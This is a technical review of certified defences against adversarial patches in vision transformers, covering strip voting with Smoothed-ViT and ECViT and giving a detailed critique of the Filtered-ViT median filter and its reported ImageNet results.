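Transformers classify single strips more accurately, which also makes the vote more accurate. At b = 19, ViT-S had a clean accuracy of 63.5% and a certified accuracy of 36.8% against 1% patches, compared with 51.5% and 22.8% for the similarly sized ResNet-50. Part of this gap came from the strip width. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on 37-pixel strips, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%, still six points below the transformer's.

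The classifier can also be shown a square block instead of a strip. The height of a patch then matters as well as its width, but an image of 224×224 pixels has 50,176 possible blocks. In tests with ViT-B that left gaps between the blocks to save time, certified accuracy was up to five points lower than with strips.

### Better training for narrow strips

A transformer trained on whole images has to learn to recognise objects from very little evidence. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) trained their model, ECViT, to do this in three stages. The model first sees about 60% of the image and learns to reconstruct the tokens of the whole image. It then sees 30% and reconstructs 60%, and finally sees a single strip and reconstructs the surrounding 30%. It learns to classify the image at the same time. With 37-pixel strips, using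 all three stages instead of one raised certified accuracy against patches covering 1% of the image from about 44.5% to 47.4%.

Chen and colleagues also changed the attention layers to process several strips in one pass through the model. They divide the image into neighbouring strips and let tokens exchange information only within their own strip. A vote at b = 37 then takes 37 passes instead of 224.

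The ImageNet results of the two systems, both with ViT-B, are as follows:

| System and strip width | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed-ViT, b = 19 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| Smoothed-ViT, b = 37 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| ECViT, b = 19 | 73.49% | 46.83% | 40.72% | 36.29% |
| ECViT, b = 37 | 78.58% | 47.39% | 41.70% | 37.26% |

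Levine and Feizi had started from a certified accuracy of 13.9% on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%, for patches of 42×42 pixels.

Chen and colleagues report that ECViT raises certified accuracy by about ten points over an ordinary ViT-B with strip voting. But their version of that baseline reached only 37.61% against 1% patches at b = 37, while Salman and colleagues had obtained 43.0% with the same type of model and strip width. Compared with Salman and colleagues' results, ECViT's gain is three to four and a half points, depending on patch size. Clean accuracy improves more, from 73.2% to 78.58%.

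Both groups certified their models against one square patch, and this affects which strip width looks best. ECViT does best at b = 37 in every column of the table, but at that width it can't certify any image against two 1% patches placed anywhere. The 19-pixel version can in principle certify some, but its clean accuracy is five points lower and its certified accuracy against one 1% patch is about half a point lower.

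Newer systems have overtaken Smoothed-ViT and ECViT as the strongest certified defences to compare a new method with. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading certified defences into derandomized smoothing, which includes Smoothed-ViT, and pixel masking, which hides parts of the image and checks whether the label changes. *CertMask* (2025) belongs to the masking group. *MRCert* (2026) takes PatchCURE as the state of the art for masking and a component of CrossCert as the state of the art for smoothing. That component recovers the correct label in the same general way as Smoothed-ViT, so voting over strips is still in use.

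## How does Filtered-ViT filter an image?

Filtered-ViT replaces each pixel with a kind of median of the pixels around it, then passes the filtered image to strip voting and a vision transformer. A few extreme values barely affect a median, so this filter, SMART-VMF, can remove small defects and leave most of the picture intact. But the filter's largest window is 7 pixels wide, and a patch covering 1% of the image is 23 pixels wide. For more than half of the pixels in such a patch, even the largest window contains only pixels the attacker chose.

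### The classical vector median filter

The median of a list of numbers is the middle one after sorting. Colours can't be sorted this way because each is a vector of red, green and blue values. Taking the median of each channel separately can produce a colour that no pixel had. For example, one pure red, one pure green and one pure blue pixel give black, because each channel has the values 255, 0 and 0, whose median is 0.

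Astola, Haavisto and Neuvo (1990), in *Vector median filters*, treated each pixel as a single vector instead. Their filter uses the fact that a median has the smallest total distance to the values in the list. It takes a square window W around a pixel, adds up the distances from each colour in the window to all the others, and outputs the colour with the smallest total:

x̂ = argmin Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, over all xᵢ in W

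Here argmin means the xᵢ that makes the sum smallest. The output is always the colour of a pixel in the window. The filter does this for every pixel and reads the original image each time, so earlier replacements don't affect later ones.

Suppose a 3×3 window contains eight grey pixels (100, 100, 100) and a red one (255, 0, 0). The red pixel is about 210 units from each grey one, so its distances to the other pixels add up to about 1,680, while each grey pixel's add up to about 210. The filter outputs grey, and the red pixel disappears. Averaging would turn the pixel pinkish and tint its neighbours too. *Vector Filtering for Color Imaging* (Lukac, Smolka and Martin, 2005) describes this property as a zero impulse response.

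The filter also keeps edges sharp. *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* (Welk, 2019) explains that the window near an edge contains pixels from both sides, and the median comes from the side with more of them. But the filter can lose small details. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine places in a 3×3 window, so the filter erases it, and repeated filtering rounds off corners. Some fine patterns survive, such as Welk's example of a checkerboard with black and white squares of one pixel. A median filter leaves it unchanged at any odd window size because each pixel's own colour always has a majority of one.

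Astola and colleagues derived the filter from a model of noise. If each pixel is the true colour plus an independent error, and the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, the colour with the smallest total distance is the most likely true one. Errors from faulty sensor elements are roughly independent. Lukac and colleagues tested filters on a photograph with 5% impulsive noise, meaning isolated, extreme errors. If such errors are independent, five or more of the nine pixels are bad in only about three of every 100,000 3×3 windows. A patch covering 1% of the image changes a fifth as many pixels, but they are adjacent and fill whole windows.

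### Why half the window is the limit

Suppose k of the n pixels in a window have one patch colour, the rest have one clean colour, and the distance between the two colours is D. The total distance to the pixels in the window is kD for the clean colour and (n − k)D for the patch colour, so the filter outputs the patch colour when k is more than n/2. That takes at least 5 pixels in a 3×3 window and 25 in a 7×7 window.

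The same limit holds when pixels have different weights and the clean colours vary. Beck and Sabach (2014), in *Weiszfeld’s Method*, give the exact condition for one of the colours, a, to be the weighted median:

‖ Σⱼ wⱼ (xⱼ − a) / ‖xⱼ − a‖ ‖ ≤ wₐ

The sum runs over all pixels of other colours, and wₐ is the total weight of the pixels with colour a. Each term is a vector of length wⱼ, so every pixel pulls the median towards its own colour with a force equal to its weight, however far away that colour is. The combined pull of the other pixels can't exceed their total weight, so a colour with more than half of the weight is always the median.

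The survey *Nonlinear vector filtering for impulsive noise removal from color images* (Celebi, Kingravi and Aslandogan, 2007) includes a family of filters that illustrates the rule by giving extra weight to the centre pixel. If the centre has weight n and the other n − 1 pixels each have weight 1, the centre has more than half the total weight, so the filter returns the image unchanged.

The filter can also output a colour that has less than half of the weight if the other pixels pull in opposite directions. If a patch on a mid-grey background has equal numbers of black and white pixels, they cancel out, and a few grey pixels in the window are enough to make the output grey. A patch with a majority in the window can therefore still be filtered out, but the attacker can choose the output by giving those patch pixels the same colour.

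A clean majority limits the damage, but the limit is loose when the majority is small. Suppose all clean colours lie within a distance r of some colour c, and the patch pixels hold a share β of the weight, with β below one half. If the median may take any colour value, the triangle inequality shows that it lies within

2(1 − β)r / (1 − 2β)

of c, whatever the patch colours are. With 16 patch pixels among 49 of equal weight, that is about 3.9r. With 24 it is 50r, which may be no protection at all.

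### How SMART-VMF weights the pixels

SMART stands for spatially adaptive, multi-scale, attention-guided, robustness-aware and task-optimised. For each pixel i and each window size s, Khanal and colleagues look for the colour

x̂ᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ = argmin Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖z − xⱼ‖, over all colours z

This differs from the classical filter in two ways. The pixels have weights wᵢⱼ, and z can be any colour, so the output can be a blend that isn't in the window. For the red, green and blue pixels above, the unrestricted median is the grey (85, 85, 85), whose total distance to them is about 625, compared with 721 for each of the original colours.

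The weights are proportional to

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / σ_c²) · exp(−‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² / σ_p²) · (1 + λaⱼ)

and are then scaled to add up to one. The first factor depends on how closely the colour of pixel j matches that of the centre pixel i. It is 1 for identical colours, 0.37 for colours σ_c apart and 0.02 for colours 2σ_c apart. The second factor does the same for the distance between their positions, pᵢ and pⱼ. In the third, aⱼ is an attention score between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much it counts.

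Weighting pixels by colour similarity can preserve thin lines that the classical filter would erase. In a 3×3 window centred on a thin dark line, six bright pixels outnumber three dark ones, so the classical filter turns the centre bright. If the bright pixels are 2σ_c away in colour, the weighting reduces their combined weight to about 0.11, compared with 3 for the dark pixels, and the centre stays dark.

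### The Weiszfeld iteration

No simple formula gives the unrestricted median, so SMART-VMF approaches it in steps. From the current estimate z, it measures the distance dⱼ = ‖z − xⱼ‖ to every colour in the window and computes a new estimate:

z ← Σⱼ (wⱼ / dⱼ) xⱼ / Σⱼ (wⱼ / dⱼ)

This is a weighted average in which distant colours count for less. The formula comes from setting the gradient of the total distance to zero and solving for z while treating the distances as fixed. Endre Weiszfeld published the method in 1937. Beck and Sabach show that the total distance never increases from one step to the next, provided that z doesn't land exactly on one of the colours. If it does, dⱼ is zero and the formula is undefined.

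SMART-VMF's first estimate is the colour of the pixel it is filtering, so its distance to that colour is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the algorithm replaces every distance below a small constant ε with ε, but this gives the starting colour a very large weight and makes the first steps very small.

How long the estimate takes to get away can be worked out for a window with two colours, although Khanal and colleagues don't do this. Let t be the fraction of the way that the estimate has moved from the patch colour to the clean colour. Each step multiplies t/(1 − t) by C/P, where C and P are the total weights of the clean and the patch pixels. After T steps,

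t / (1 − t) = (C/P)ᵀ · ε/D

The following figures assume that ε/D is one millionth and all weights are equal. For an isolated bad pixel in a 3×3 window, C/P is 8, and the estimate moves only 3% of the way towards the clean colour in five steps but 94% in eight. If the patch covers 16 of the 49 pixels in a 7×7 window, the estimate needs about 20 steps to get halfway. With too few steps, the filter returns something close to the original colour even where clean pixels are a clear majority. Khanal and colleagues give neither ε nor the number of steps.

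Beck and Sabach describe a better starting point: the colour in the window with the smallest total distance, which is the output of the classical filter. If that colour isn't already the optimum, the method moves away from it in the direction that lowers the total fastest. Later estimates then never land on one of the window's colours.

### Combining the three windows

SMART-VMF computes a median for windows of side 3, 5 and 7. It then rates each one by its residual, the weighted average distance between the median and the pixels in the window:

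eₛ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖x̂ᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ − xⱼ‖

A low residual means that the colours in the window agree. The filtered pixel is a weighted average of the three medians, with weights from a softmax:

πₛ = exp(−eₛ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(−eᵤ/τ), with u running over 3, 5 and 7

A small τ gives almost all the weight to the window with the lowest residual, while a large τ weights all three windows about equally. Khanal and colleagues argue that this weighting lets the scale most consistent with the local image dominate. Their argument makes sense around fine detail in a clean image, where a small window may contain one surface and a large window several.

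Pixels can also agree because they all belong to a patch. For example, a 3×3 block of one wrong colour might sit on a plain background, with a distance D between the two colours and equal weights for all pixels. The 3×3 window around the block's central pixel contains only the block, so its median is the wrong colour and its residual is zero. The two larger windows contain mostly clean pixels, so their medians are the right colour, but they also contain the block, which raises their residuals to 0.36D and 0.18D.

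The softmax therefore gives the most weight to the one window that produces the wrong colour. At τ = D/10, that colour makes up 84% of the output, and even a very large τ can't reduce it below a third. A plain 5×5 or 7×7 median would have removed it completely. This example comes from analysing the equations, not from an experiment, but it applies wherever a small window fits inside a patch and a larger one doesn't.

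### The cost of filtering

The three windows contain 9 + 25 + 49 = 83 entries. Each Weiszfeld step needs one distance per entry, so a 224×224-pixel image requires about 4.2 million distances per step. The classical filter compares every pair of pixels in the window, which takes 1,176 distances for a 7×7 window alone, but it does this only once.

Khanal and colleagues write that the filter adds no significant overhead because it runs in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method can still be slow, but the claim is plausible here. Ten steps require about 42 million distance calculations, done once per image, while strip voting with every strip runs the transformer 224 times.

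### A 7×7 window against a 23×23 patch

The counts below are calculated from the published window sizes. They apply to a 23×23 patch away from the edge of the image, with all pixels in a window treated equally. A 7×7 window extends 3 pixels in each direction from its centre, so it lies entirely inside the patch when its centre is at least 3 pixels in from the patch's border pixels. These centres form a 17×17 square, which contains 289 of the patch's 529 pixels.

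| Window side | Patch pixels whose window is all patch | Patch pixels with a patch majority | Patch pixels with a clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 441 | 525 | 4 |
| 5 | 361 | 517 | 12 |
| 7 | 289 | 509 | 20 |

Even along the straight sides of the patch, a 7×7 window centred on a border pixel contains 28 patch pixels and 21 clean ones. Clean pixels are the majority at only 20 positions, five at each corner, so the patch loses its corners but keeps about 96% of its area.

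No choice of σ_c, σ_p, λ or τ can recover the scene at the 289 inner pixels, because their windows contain only patch pixels. Each Weiszfeld step averages the colours in the window with positive weights, and the fusion averages the three results, so the output is a mixture of patch colours.

A 7×7 window contains more clean pixels than patch pixels, wherever it is centred, only if a square patch is no larger than 4×4. That is about a thirtieth of the area of a 1% patch. At the centre of a 23×23 patch, a window needs to be 33×33 to contain mostly clean pixels. Such a window has 1,089 entries, 13 times as many as SMART-VMF's three windows together.

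Khanal and colleagues placed their patches in the corner of an image, where the filter has even fewer clean pixels to use because two sides of the patch lie against the image's edge. The algorithm doesn't specify what happens when a window extends past the edge. If the filter leaves out the missing positions, the 7×7 window contains only patch pixels for 400 of the patch's 529 pixels, and patch pixels are the majority for 524.

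The filter can smooth the texture inside a patch. If neighbouring patch pixels varied independently, an unweighted 7×7 median would reduce the variation to roughly a fifth. This could stop attacks that depend on exact pixel values, such as the patches of Karmon and colleagues that failed after a one-pixel shift. But an attack can also use broad areas of colour, which smoothing hardly affects. For example, stripes 4 pixels wide pass through the same median unchanged except near their ends.

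### Do the weights help against a patch?

The colour factor compares each pixel with the centre pixel, which may be the one that needs replacing. If the centre pixel is in a patch, the factor gives more weight to other patch pixels of similar colour. At the very corner of a patch, a 7×7 window contains 16 patch pixels and 33 clean ones, so with equal weights the clean pixels outweigh the patch pixels. But if the patch is a single colour more than 0.85σ_c from the clean background, the colour factor makes the patch pixels outweigh the clean ones, and the filter leaves the patch's corners in place too.

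The red pixel in the grey window shows the same effect. The centre always matches itself, so its own colour factor is 1. In a 7×7 window, the 48 neighbours together have less weight than the centre if

48 · exp(−D² / σ_c²) < 1

which means that D is more than about 2σ_c. The centre then holds over half of the weight and the filter returns it unchanged, although the classical filter would have removed it. The distance factor makes this easier still by shrinking the neighbours' weights.

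Celebi and colleagues describe the kernel vector median filter, which compares the centre pixel with the median of the window. It keeps the centre pixel if the two are close and moves its output towards the median if they are far apart. It therefore treats a large difference as a sign of damage, whereas SMART-VMF treats it as a reason to ignore the neighbours.

The choice of σ_c is a compromise that the paper doesn't discuss. If σ_c is large compared with the contrast inside the patch, the weights are nearly equal and the filter smooths texture. If it is small, the filter preserves both clean detail and the patch's texture. Neither choice replaces the patch's interior. The factor does benefit clean pixels next to a patch, because it reduces the weight of patch pixels in their windows. Khanal and colleagues found lower accuracy when they removed the factor, most plausibly because it helps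 preserve the clean part of the image.

The attention factor is harder to justify. Filtered-ViT multiplies each pixel's weight by 1 + λaⱼ, so pixels that attract attention count for more, and on an attacked image those pixels may belong to the patch. Gu and colleagues found that transformers' attention shifts towards adversarial patches, and Khanal and colleagues themselves write that artefacts in medical images often "dominate attention maps". Khanal and colleagues read the factor as biasing the filter towards reliable tokens. That may be right on a clean image, where attention often falls on the main object and the factor would protect its details.

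If λ = 1 and the attention score is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, each patch pixel counts twice. In a 7×7 window, 17 patch pixels out of 49 then hold a majority of the weight, whereas 25 would be needed if all pixels counted equally. A clean pixel touching the side of the patch has 21 patch pixels in its window, so without the colour factor, the filter would give it a patch colour and the patch would grow. Reversing the sign of λ would reduce the weight of the patch pixels, but it would also reduce the weight of the main object's pixels whenever the object attracts attention.

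It is also unclear where the attention scores come from. The algorithm uses a map "if A is given" and otherwise sets every score to zero, so the factor has no effect. The filter runs before the transformer, so getting a map from that transformer would require an extra pass over the unfiltered image, with the patch still in it. A separate model could supply the map, but Khanal and colleagues don't mention one. If the map has one value for each 16×16 tile, the factor also has no effect when the whole window lies inside one tile, because it scales all the weights equally. With a 7×7 window, this happens at 100 of the 256 positions in a tile.

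### From the filtered image to a label

The filtered image is the same size as the original and goes straight to strip voting. The filter doesn't reduce the number of corrupted tokens. A 23×23 patch in a corner still covers parts of four tiles after filtering. Its colours may be smoother, but almost all of its area still has colours derived from the attacker's pixels.

Filtering first can let a patch affect more strips. Each filtered pixel depends on original pixels up to 3 positions away, so a patch 23 pixels wide can influence a region 29 pixels wide. With strips 19 pixels wide, the number of strips that one patch can affect rises from 41 to 47, and the lead needed for a guarantee rises from more than 82 votes to more than 94. For four corner patches, the number of strips rises from 64 to 70, and the lead needed rises from more than 128 votes to more than 140. The safety margin that Khanal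 and colleagues use for robust accuracy doesn't include these extra pixels.

The attention map could remove the guarantee altogether. If a transformer computes the map from the whole image, a patch in one corner can change the scores everywhere, and therefore the weights for every pixel. Levine and Feizi's proof relies on some strips being free of the attacker's influence, which would no longer be certain for any strip. Leaving out the attention factor and filtering each strip after cutting it out would restore the original count of 41. However, each pixel appears in 19 of the 19-pixel strips, so the filter would have to do 19 times as much work.

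The paper's discussion of its results describes a different mechanism, in which the filter reduces the weight of tokens that deviate from a von Mises–Fisher distribution (a probability distribution over directions) and SMART-VMF is a training objective that keeps token representations stable. None of this appears in the equations or the algorithm, which work on pixels before any token exists and contain nothing that the model learns, despite "task-optimised" in the name. Khanal and colleagues also don't report the values of σ_c, σ_p, λ and τ, so another group could implement the equations but not be sure of reproducing the filter used for the published results.

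## What do the Filtered-ViT experiments show?

With a 1% patch in each corner of the image, Filtered-ViT had a robust accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 31.2% for Smoothed-ViT, which votes over strips without filtering first. Khanal and colleagues also found that Filtered-ViT outperformed all three baselines in their six other settings. But the reported accuracies don't fit their definitions, the baseline scores often differ from those in the original papers, and the filter may not be the only difference between the systems. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that the filter itself works.

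### The set-up

Khanal and colleagues tested on ImageNet's validation images and made the patches with LaVAN. Four settings use a single patch covering 1%, 2%, 3% or 4% of the image, and the other three use two, three or four patches of 1% each. They put every patch in a corner because an attacker might avoid the main object, and because artefacts in medical scans often appear near the edge.

The baselines are Smoothed-ViT, ECViT and a ResNet50 with strip voting. All models had the same training settings, with up to 100 epochs (passes through the training images). Training stopped early if robust accuracy on validation images did not improve for 10 epochs. If the validation images were also the test images, picking the best epoch would have raised every score a little.

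Khanal and colleagues don't say which model supplied the gradients for the attack. They also report no result for an undefended transformer, so readers can't tell how strong the patches were. If an undefended transformer had kept 50% accuracy under the same four patches, Filtered-ViT's 46.3% would be no improvement.

The printed attack algorithm also has a sign error. It subtracts the gradient of the target label's score, which would make that label less likely, although the stated objective is to make it more likely. This is probably a misprint, but an attack run this way would have been almost harmless.

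### Accuracy in the seven settings

This table gives the robust accuracy that Khanal and colleagues report, in per cent.

| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT | ECViT | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2 | 43.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| Two of 1% | 51.9 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
| Three of 1% | 48.4 | 39.9 | 29.8 | 23.5 |
| Four of 1% | 46.3 | 31.2 | 23.2 | 18.3 |
| One of 2% | 46.7 | 40.1 | 32.5 | 28.6 |
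| One of 3% | 40.2 | 38.4 | 27.0 | 21.1 |
| One of 4% | 36.7 | 35.3 | 24.7 | 20.1 |

The next one gives clean accuracy in the same settings.

| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT | ECViT | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 85.1 | 77.8 | 72.2 | 67.5 |
| Two of 1% | 84.2 | 76.6 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| Three of 1% | 82.5 | 71.3 | 65.6 | 59.5 |
| Four of 1% | 79.8 | 63.3 | 59.6 | 52.7 |
| One of 2% | 77.4 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
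| One of 3% | 72.4 | 69.6 | 64.1 | 56.9 |
| One of 4% | 67.5 | 64.7 | 61.3 | 49.9 |

Filtered-ViT lost 6.9 points of robust accuracy when the attack went from one 1% patch to four, while the baselines lost between 11.9 and 13.7. Its lead over Smoothed-ViT was 9.4 points with one or two patches and 8.5 with three, then jumped to 15.1 with four because Smoothed-ViT lost 8.7 points in that last step.

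The headline result depends on this drop between three and four patches, which is hard to explain. Any three corners include both sides of the image, so with strips 19 pixels wide, three corner patches touch 64 strips, and so do four. The fourth patch gives the attacker more pixels in those strips but doesn't affect any more votes.

Filtered-ViT lost 16.5 points when a single patch grew from 1% to 4%, more than ECViT (12.2), ResNet50 (10.1) or Smoothed-ViT (8.5). Khanal and colleagues nevertheless write that it "degrades more slowly" than the others as patches grow. As a share of its score at 1%, its loss was 31%, slightly smaller than those of ECViT and ResNet50 but much larger than Smoothed-ViT's 19%. Its lead over Smoothed-ViT shrank from 9.4 points to 6.6, then 1.8 and finally 1.4 as the patch grew.

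A local filter should help less against larger patches, but even the 1% patch, at 23 pixels wide, is too large for SMART-VMF to remove, since its largest window is 7 pixels wide. Filtered-ViT's 9.4-point lead at 1% therefore needs another explanation. The filter may have smoothed away fine texture that the attack relied on. Or Filtered-ViT may have had a better classifier. Over the seven settings, it led Smoothed-ViT by an average of 7.5 points in robust accuracy and 7.3 in clean accuracy, and the two leads tended to be large in the same settings.

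### Several small patches or one large one?

This table shows how many percentage points higher robust accuracy was with several 1% patches than with one large patch of the same total area.

| Total patched area | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT | ECViT | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +5.2 | +2.4 | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| 3% | +8.2 | +1.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| 4% | +9.6 | −4.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

When patches covered 2% or 3% of the image in total, all four systems did better against several patches than against one. Khanal and colleagues say that a growing number of patches is typically the hardest scenario for existing models, but at equal total area only the 4% results support this. Even at 4%, the two layouts should be almost equally hard for a defence that votes over strips. With strips 19 pixels wide, one 4% patch in a corner touches 63 strips, and four 1% patches in the corners touch 64.

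An attacker who can cover 4% of the image can also choose the layout. One large patch is more effective against Filtered-ViT, leaving 36.7% robust accuracy, while four small patches are more effective against Smoothed-ViT, leaving 31.2%. If each system faces the worse of its two layouts, Filtered-ViT leads by 5.5 points, not 15.1. At 3% coverage, the lead is only 1.8 points.

### Why does clean accuracy change?

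Clean accuracy should be a single number for each model, because it doesn't involve an attack. Salman et al. and Chen et al. both report it that way. But in the results above, Filtered-ViT's clean accuracy ranges from 85.1% down to 67.5%, depending on the patches. Khanal et al. define clean accuracy on "unperturbed data" and don't explain why it changes.

The Filtered-ViT experiments may have used a separately trained model for each setting. Since training stopped according to robust accuracy, each attack could then have led to a different model. But PatchGuard also has a separate model for each patch size, and Salman and colleagues list its clean accuracy as 55.1% for the 1% model and 54.1% for the 3% model, a drop of only one point. Over the same range of sizes, Filtered-ViT's clean accuracy fell by 12.7 points.

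Another possibility is that the "clean" scores come from attacked images and only require the correct label to win the vote, while the "robust" scores require it to win by a safety margin. That would explain why clean accuracy falls as patches get larger or more numerous. Filtered-ViT's robust accuracy in the usual sense would then be 79.8% against four patches. But nothing in the paper confirms this, and it would make the high scores even harder to believe.

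The scores are also surprisingly high. Salman and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 81.8% for an undefended ViT-B, which strip voting at width 19 lowered by about 12 points. Filtered-ViT also has to classify from narrow strips, after a filter has removed some detail, yet it reaches 85.1%. A larger transformer or more pretraining could explain this, but Khanal and colleagues don't report their transformer's size or pretraining. The comparison with Smoothed-ViT would be unfair if Filtered-ViT alone had the stronger transformer.

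The printed formula for clean accuracy makes this harder to explain. It gives the share of strips that the classifier labels correctly, not the share of images that the vote labels correctly. An image with 60% of its strips labelled correctly would count as 60% correct, although the vote would label it correctly.

The formula doesn't give the 77.8% that Khanal and colleagues report when it is applied to the published Smoothed-ViT model with 19-pixel strips. The vote is wrong for 30.7% of images, and at most half of the strips can be correct for each of those. Another 25.5% have a correct vote but no certificate against a 1% patch, so at most 153 of the 224 strips can be correct for each. If every strip were correct for the remaining 43.8%, the average would be 76.6%, which is a rough upper limit. Khanal and colleagues must therefore have used a better Smoothed-ViT model than the published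 one, or a different formula.

### What does the robust score measure?

Khanal and colleagues count an image as robust only if the correct label wins by more than 2Δ votes, where Δ is the number of strips a patch can touch. They don't say whether the votes come from clean or attacked images, which changes what the score means.

If the votes come from clean images, the score is a certified accuracy and the LaVAN patches don't affect it. Smoothed-ViT should then score the same against three and four corner patches, since both touch the same strips, but it scored 39.9% and 31.2%. Multiplying Δ by the number of patches doesn't explain these scores either. With 19-pixel strips, three patches would require a lead of 246 votes when there are only 224, so every score would be zero.

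The changing scores are more consistent with counting votes on attacked images. If votes are counted this way, the measure is stricter than ordinary robust accuracy and also provides a guarantee for one patch. If the correct label leads by more than 2Δ with one patch in a corner, it still wins when that patch is replaced with any other pattern, because the replacement can change at most Δ votes. The guarantee doesn't cover a patch in any other position.

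The margin has to be larger for several patches. With 19-pixel strips, it is 128 votes against four corner patches and 82 against one. The paper defines Δ only for one patch, gives no correction for more, and does not account for the filter spreading a patch's influence to other strips. The 46.3% is therefore best read as a result against one particular attack, without any guarantee.

Smoothed-ViT's 43.8% against one 1% patch equals its published certified accuracy, but the scores for larger patches differ. Salman and colleagues certified 38.3% for 2% patches and 34.3% for 3% patches, while Khanal and colleagues report 40.1% and 38.4%. If the 43.8% is a certified accuracy and Filtered-ViT's 53.2% comes from attacked images, the 9.4-point lead is the difference between a lower bound on worst-case accuracy and a result from one attack. Smoothed-ViT's accuracy under the same patches could then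 be much higher than 43.8%.

### Do the baselines match their original papers?

Two different models are called ECViT. Chen and colleagues use the name for a certified defence. *ECViT* (Qian, 2025) describes a separate model, a small classifier with 4.9 million parameters for devices with little computing power. It has no defence against patches, and Qian tested it on small datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a ten-label subset of ImageNet, but not on the full ImageNet.

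Khanal and colleagues, citing Qian, call ECViT a leading defence and say that its "consensus mechanism" fails when there are several patches. Qian's classifier has no such mechanism. The closest thing is a step that merges several copies of the class token. The description better fits the system by Chen and colleagues, which takes a vote.

The scores don't settle which model was tested as ECViT in the Filtered-ViT experiments. A note under the results indicates that every model classified strips, so strip voting may have been added to Qian's classifier. If so, ECViT's 72.2% clean accuracy and 36.9% robust accuracy would be surprisingly good for such a small model. The similarly sized ViT-T tested by Salman and colleagues had 52.3% clean accuracy and 27.3% certified accuracy with 19-pixel strips. If the certified defence was tested instead, the scores are well below the published ones.

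The table compares the baseline scores with the originals. Ranges cover strip widths of 19, 25 and 37 pixels, and the robust and certified figures are for a single 1% patch.

| System | Clean, Khanal and colleagues | Clean, earlier papers | Robust, Khanal and colleagues | Certified, earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed-ViT (ViT-B) | 77.8% | 69.3–73.2% | 43.8% | 43.0–44.0% |
| ResNet50, tested by Salman and colleagues | 67.5% | 51.5–57.8% | 30.2% | 22.8–23.8% |
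| ResNet50, tested by Chen and colleagues | 67.5% | 62.0–67.6% | 30.2% | 27.2–30.1% |
| ECViT, the certified defence | 72.2% | 73.5–78.6% | 36.9% | 46.6–47.4% |

The ResNet50 scores are close to those Chen and colleagues reported, but no single strip width in their tests gives both 67.5% clean accuracy and 30.2% certified accuracy. Smoothed-ViT's clean accuracy is higher than the original paper reported at any width. Differences in training could explain this, since Salman and Chen also got different results from the same type of network.

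The certified ECViT is a much stronger competitor than the one in the comparison. Against single patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, Filtered-ViT's robust accuracy is only 5.8, 5.0 and 2.9 points above the certified accuracy that Chen and colleagues reached with 37-pixel strips. But the certified figures hold for any patch content at any position, while Filtered-ViT was tested against one attack with patches in the corners, so its worst-case accuracy could easily be lower than ECViT's.

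The comparison also leaves out other defences designed for several patches. *Towards safeguarding convolutional neural networks against physical corruptions* (2023), a University of British Columbia thesis, describes TVR, which removes suspicious regions from an image in one scan. According to the thesis, TVR stops attacks with one or several patches and is the first defence to handle several. It was designed for convolutional networks and would need some adaptation for a comparison with Filtered-ViT, but a filter placed in front of the classifier could have been an informative baseline.

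### Which parts of the filter matter?

Khanal and colleagues also removed or simplified parts of SMART-VMF one at a time.

| Version of the filter | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SMART-VMF | 51.7% | 84.6% | – |
| One 5×5 window only | 45.6% | 82.7% | −6.1 |
| No colour similarity | 46.9% | 82.1% | −4.8 |
| "Uniform fusion" | 47.1% | 83.0% | −4.6 |
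| No distance factor | 47.5% | 83.2% | −4.2 |
| No attention factor | 48.3% | 83.0% | −3.4 |
| "Mean fusion" | 48.8% | 83.3% | −2.9 |

All six changes lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and using a single window size lowered robust accuracy the most. Removing the colour factor, the attention factor or the combination of three windows made robust accuracy worse, so the results don't support the concern that these features would protect a patch. Robust accuracy may have fallen because the features mainly preserve detail in the clean part of the image, but this probably isn't the full explanation, since clean accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.5 points.

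It is unclear which attack these tests used. The full filter's scores match none of the seven settings in the main results. The closest setting, two 1% patches, has 51.9% robust accuracy and 84.2% clean accuracy. The averages over the four settings with 1% patches, 50.0% and 82.9%, don't match either.

"Mean fusion" and "uniform fusion" both sound like an equally weighted average of the three windows. Khanal and colleagues don't explain how they differ, but their scores are 1.7 points apart. If the two versions are identical, two runs of the same system can differ by 1.7 points, and the ranking of the middle rows means little.

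The weakened filters also kept most of Filtered-ViT's advantage in clean accuracy. Their lowest clean accuracy was 82.1%, compared with at most 77.8% for Smoothed-ViT, so something shared by all versions of Filtered-ViT adds at least four points. Filtering is an unlikely cause because it can only remove information from an image, so the transformer or its training seems more plausible.

A run with exactly the same transformer and no filter would settle this. Smoothed-ViT is supposed to be that run, but the differences in clean accuracy cast doubt on that. A run with the classical vector median filter would also show whether the added weights and windows are worth including.

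Khanal and colleagues' explanation for their results relies on a von Mises–Fisher distribution of tokens, which they never define in their method. The component tests can't support this explanation because all six changes are to a filter that works on pixels, not tokens.

### Two medical cases

Khanal and colleagues then applied Filtered-ViT to two medical images with ordinary artefacts and no attacker. The first is a chest X-ray showing a pacemaker, which a classifier can mistake for a lung mass. A standard vision transformer made this mistake in 74% of trials and Filtered-ViT in 36%. The second is a brain MRI in which a magnetic artefact caused a dark spot that resembles a small bleed. The standard transformer misread it in 85% of cases and Filtered-ViT in 58%.

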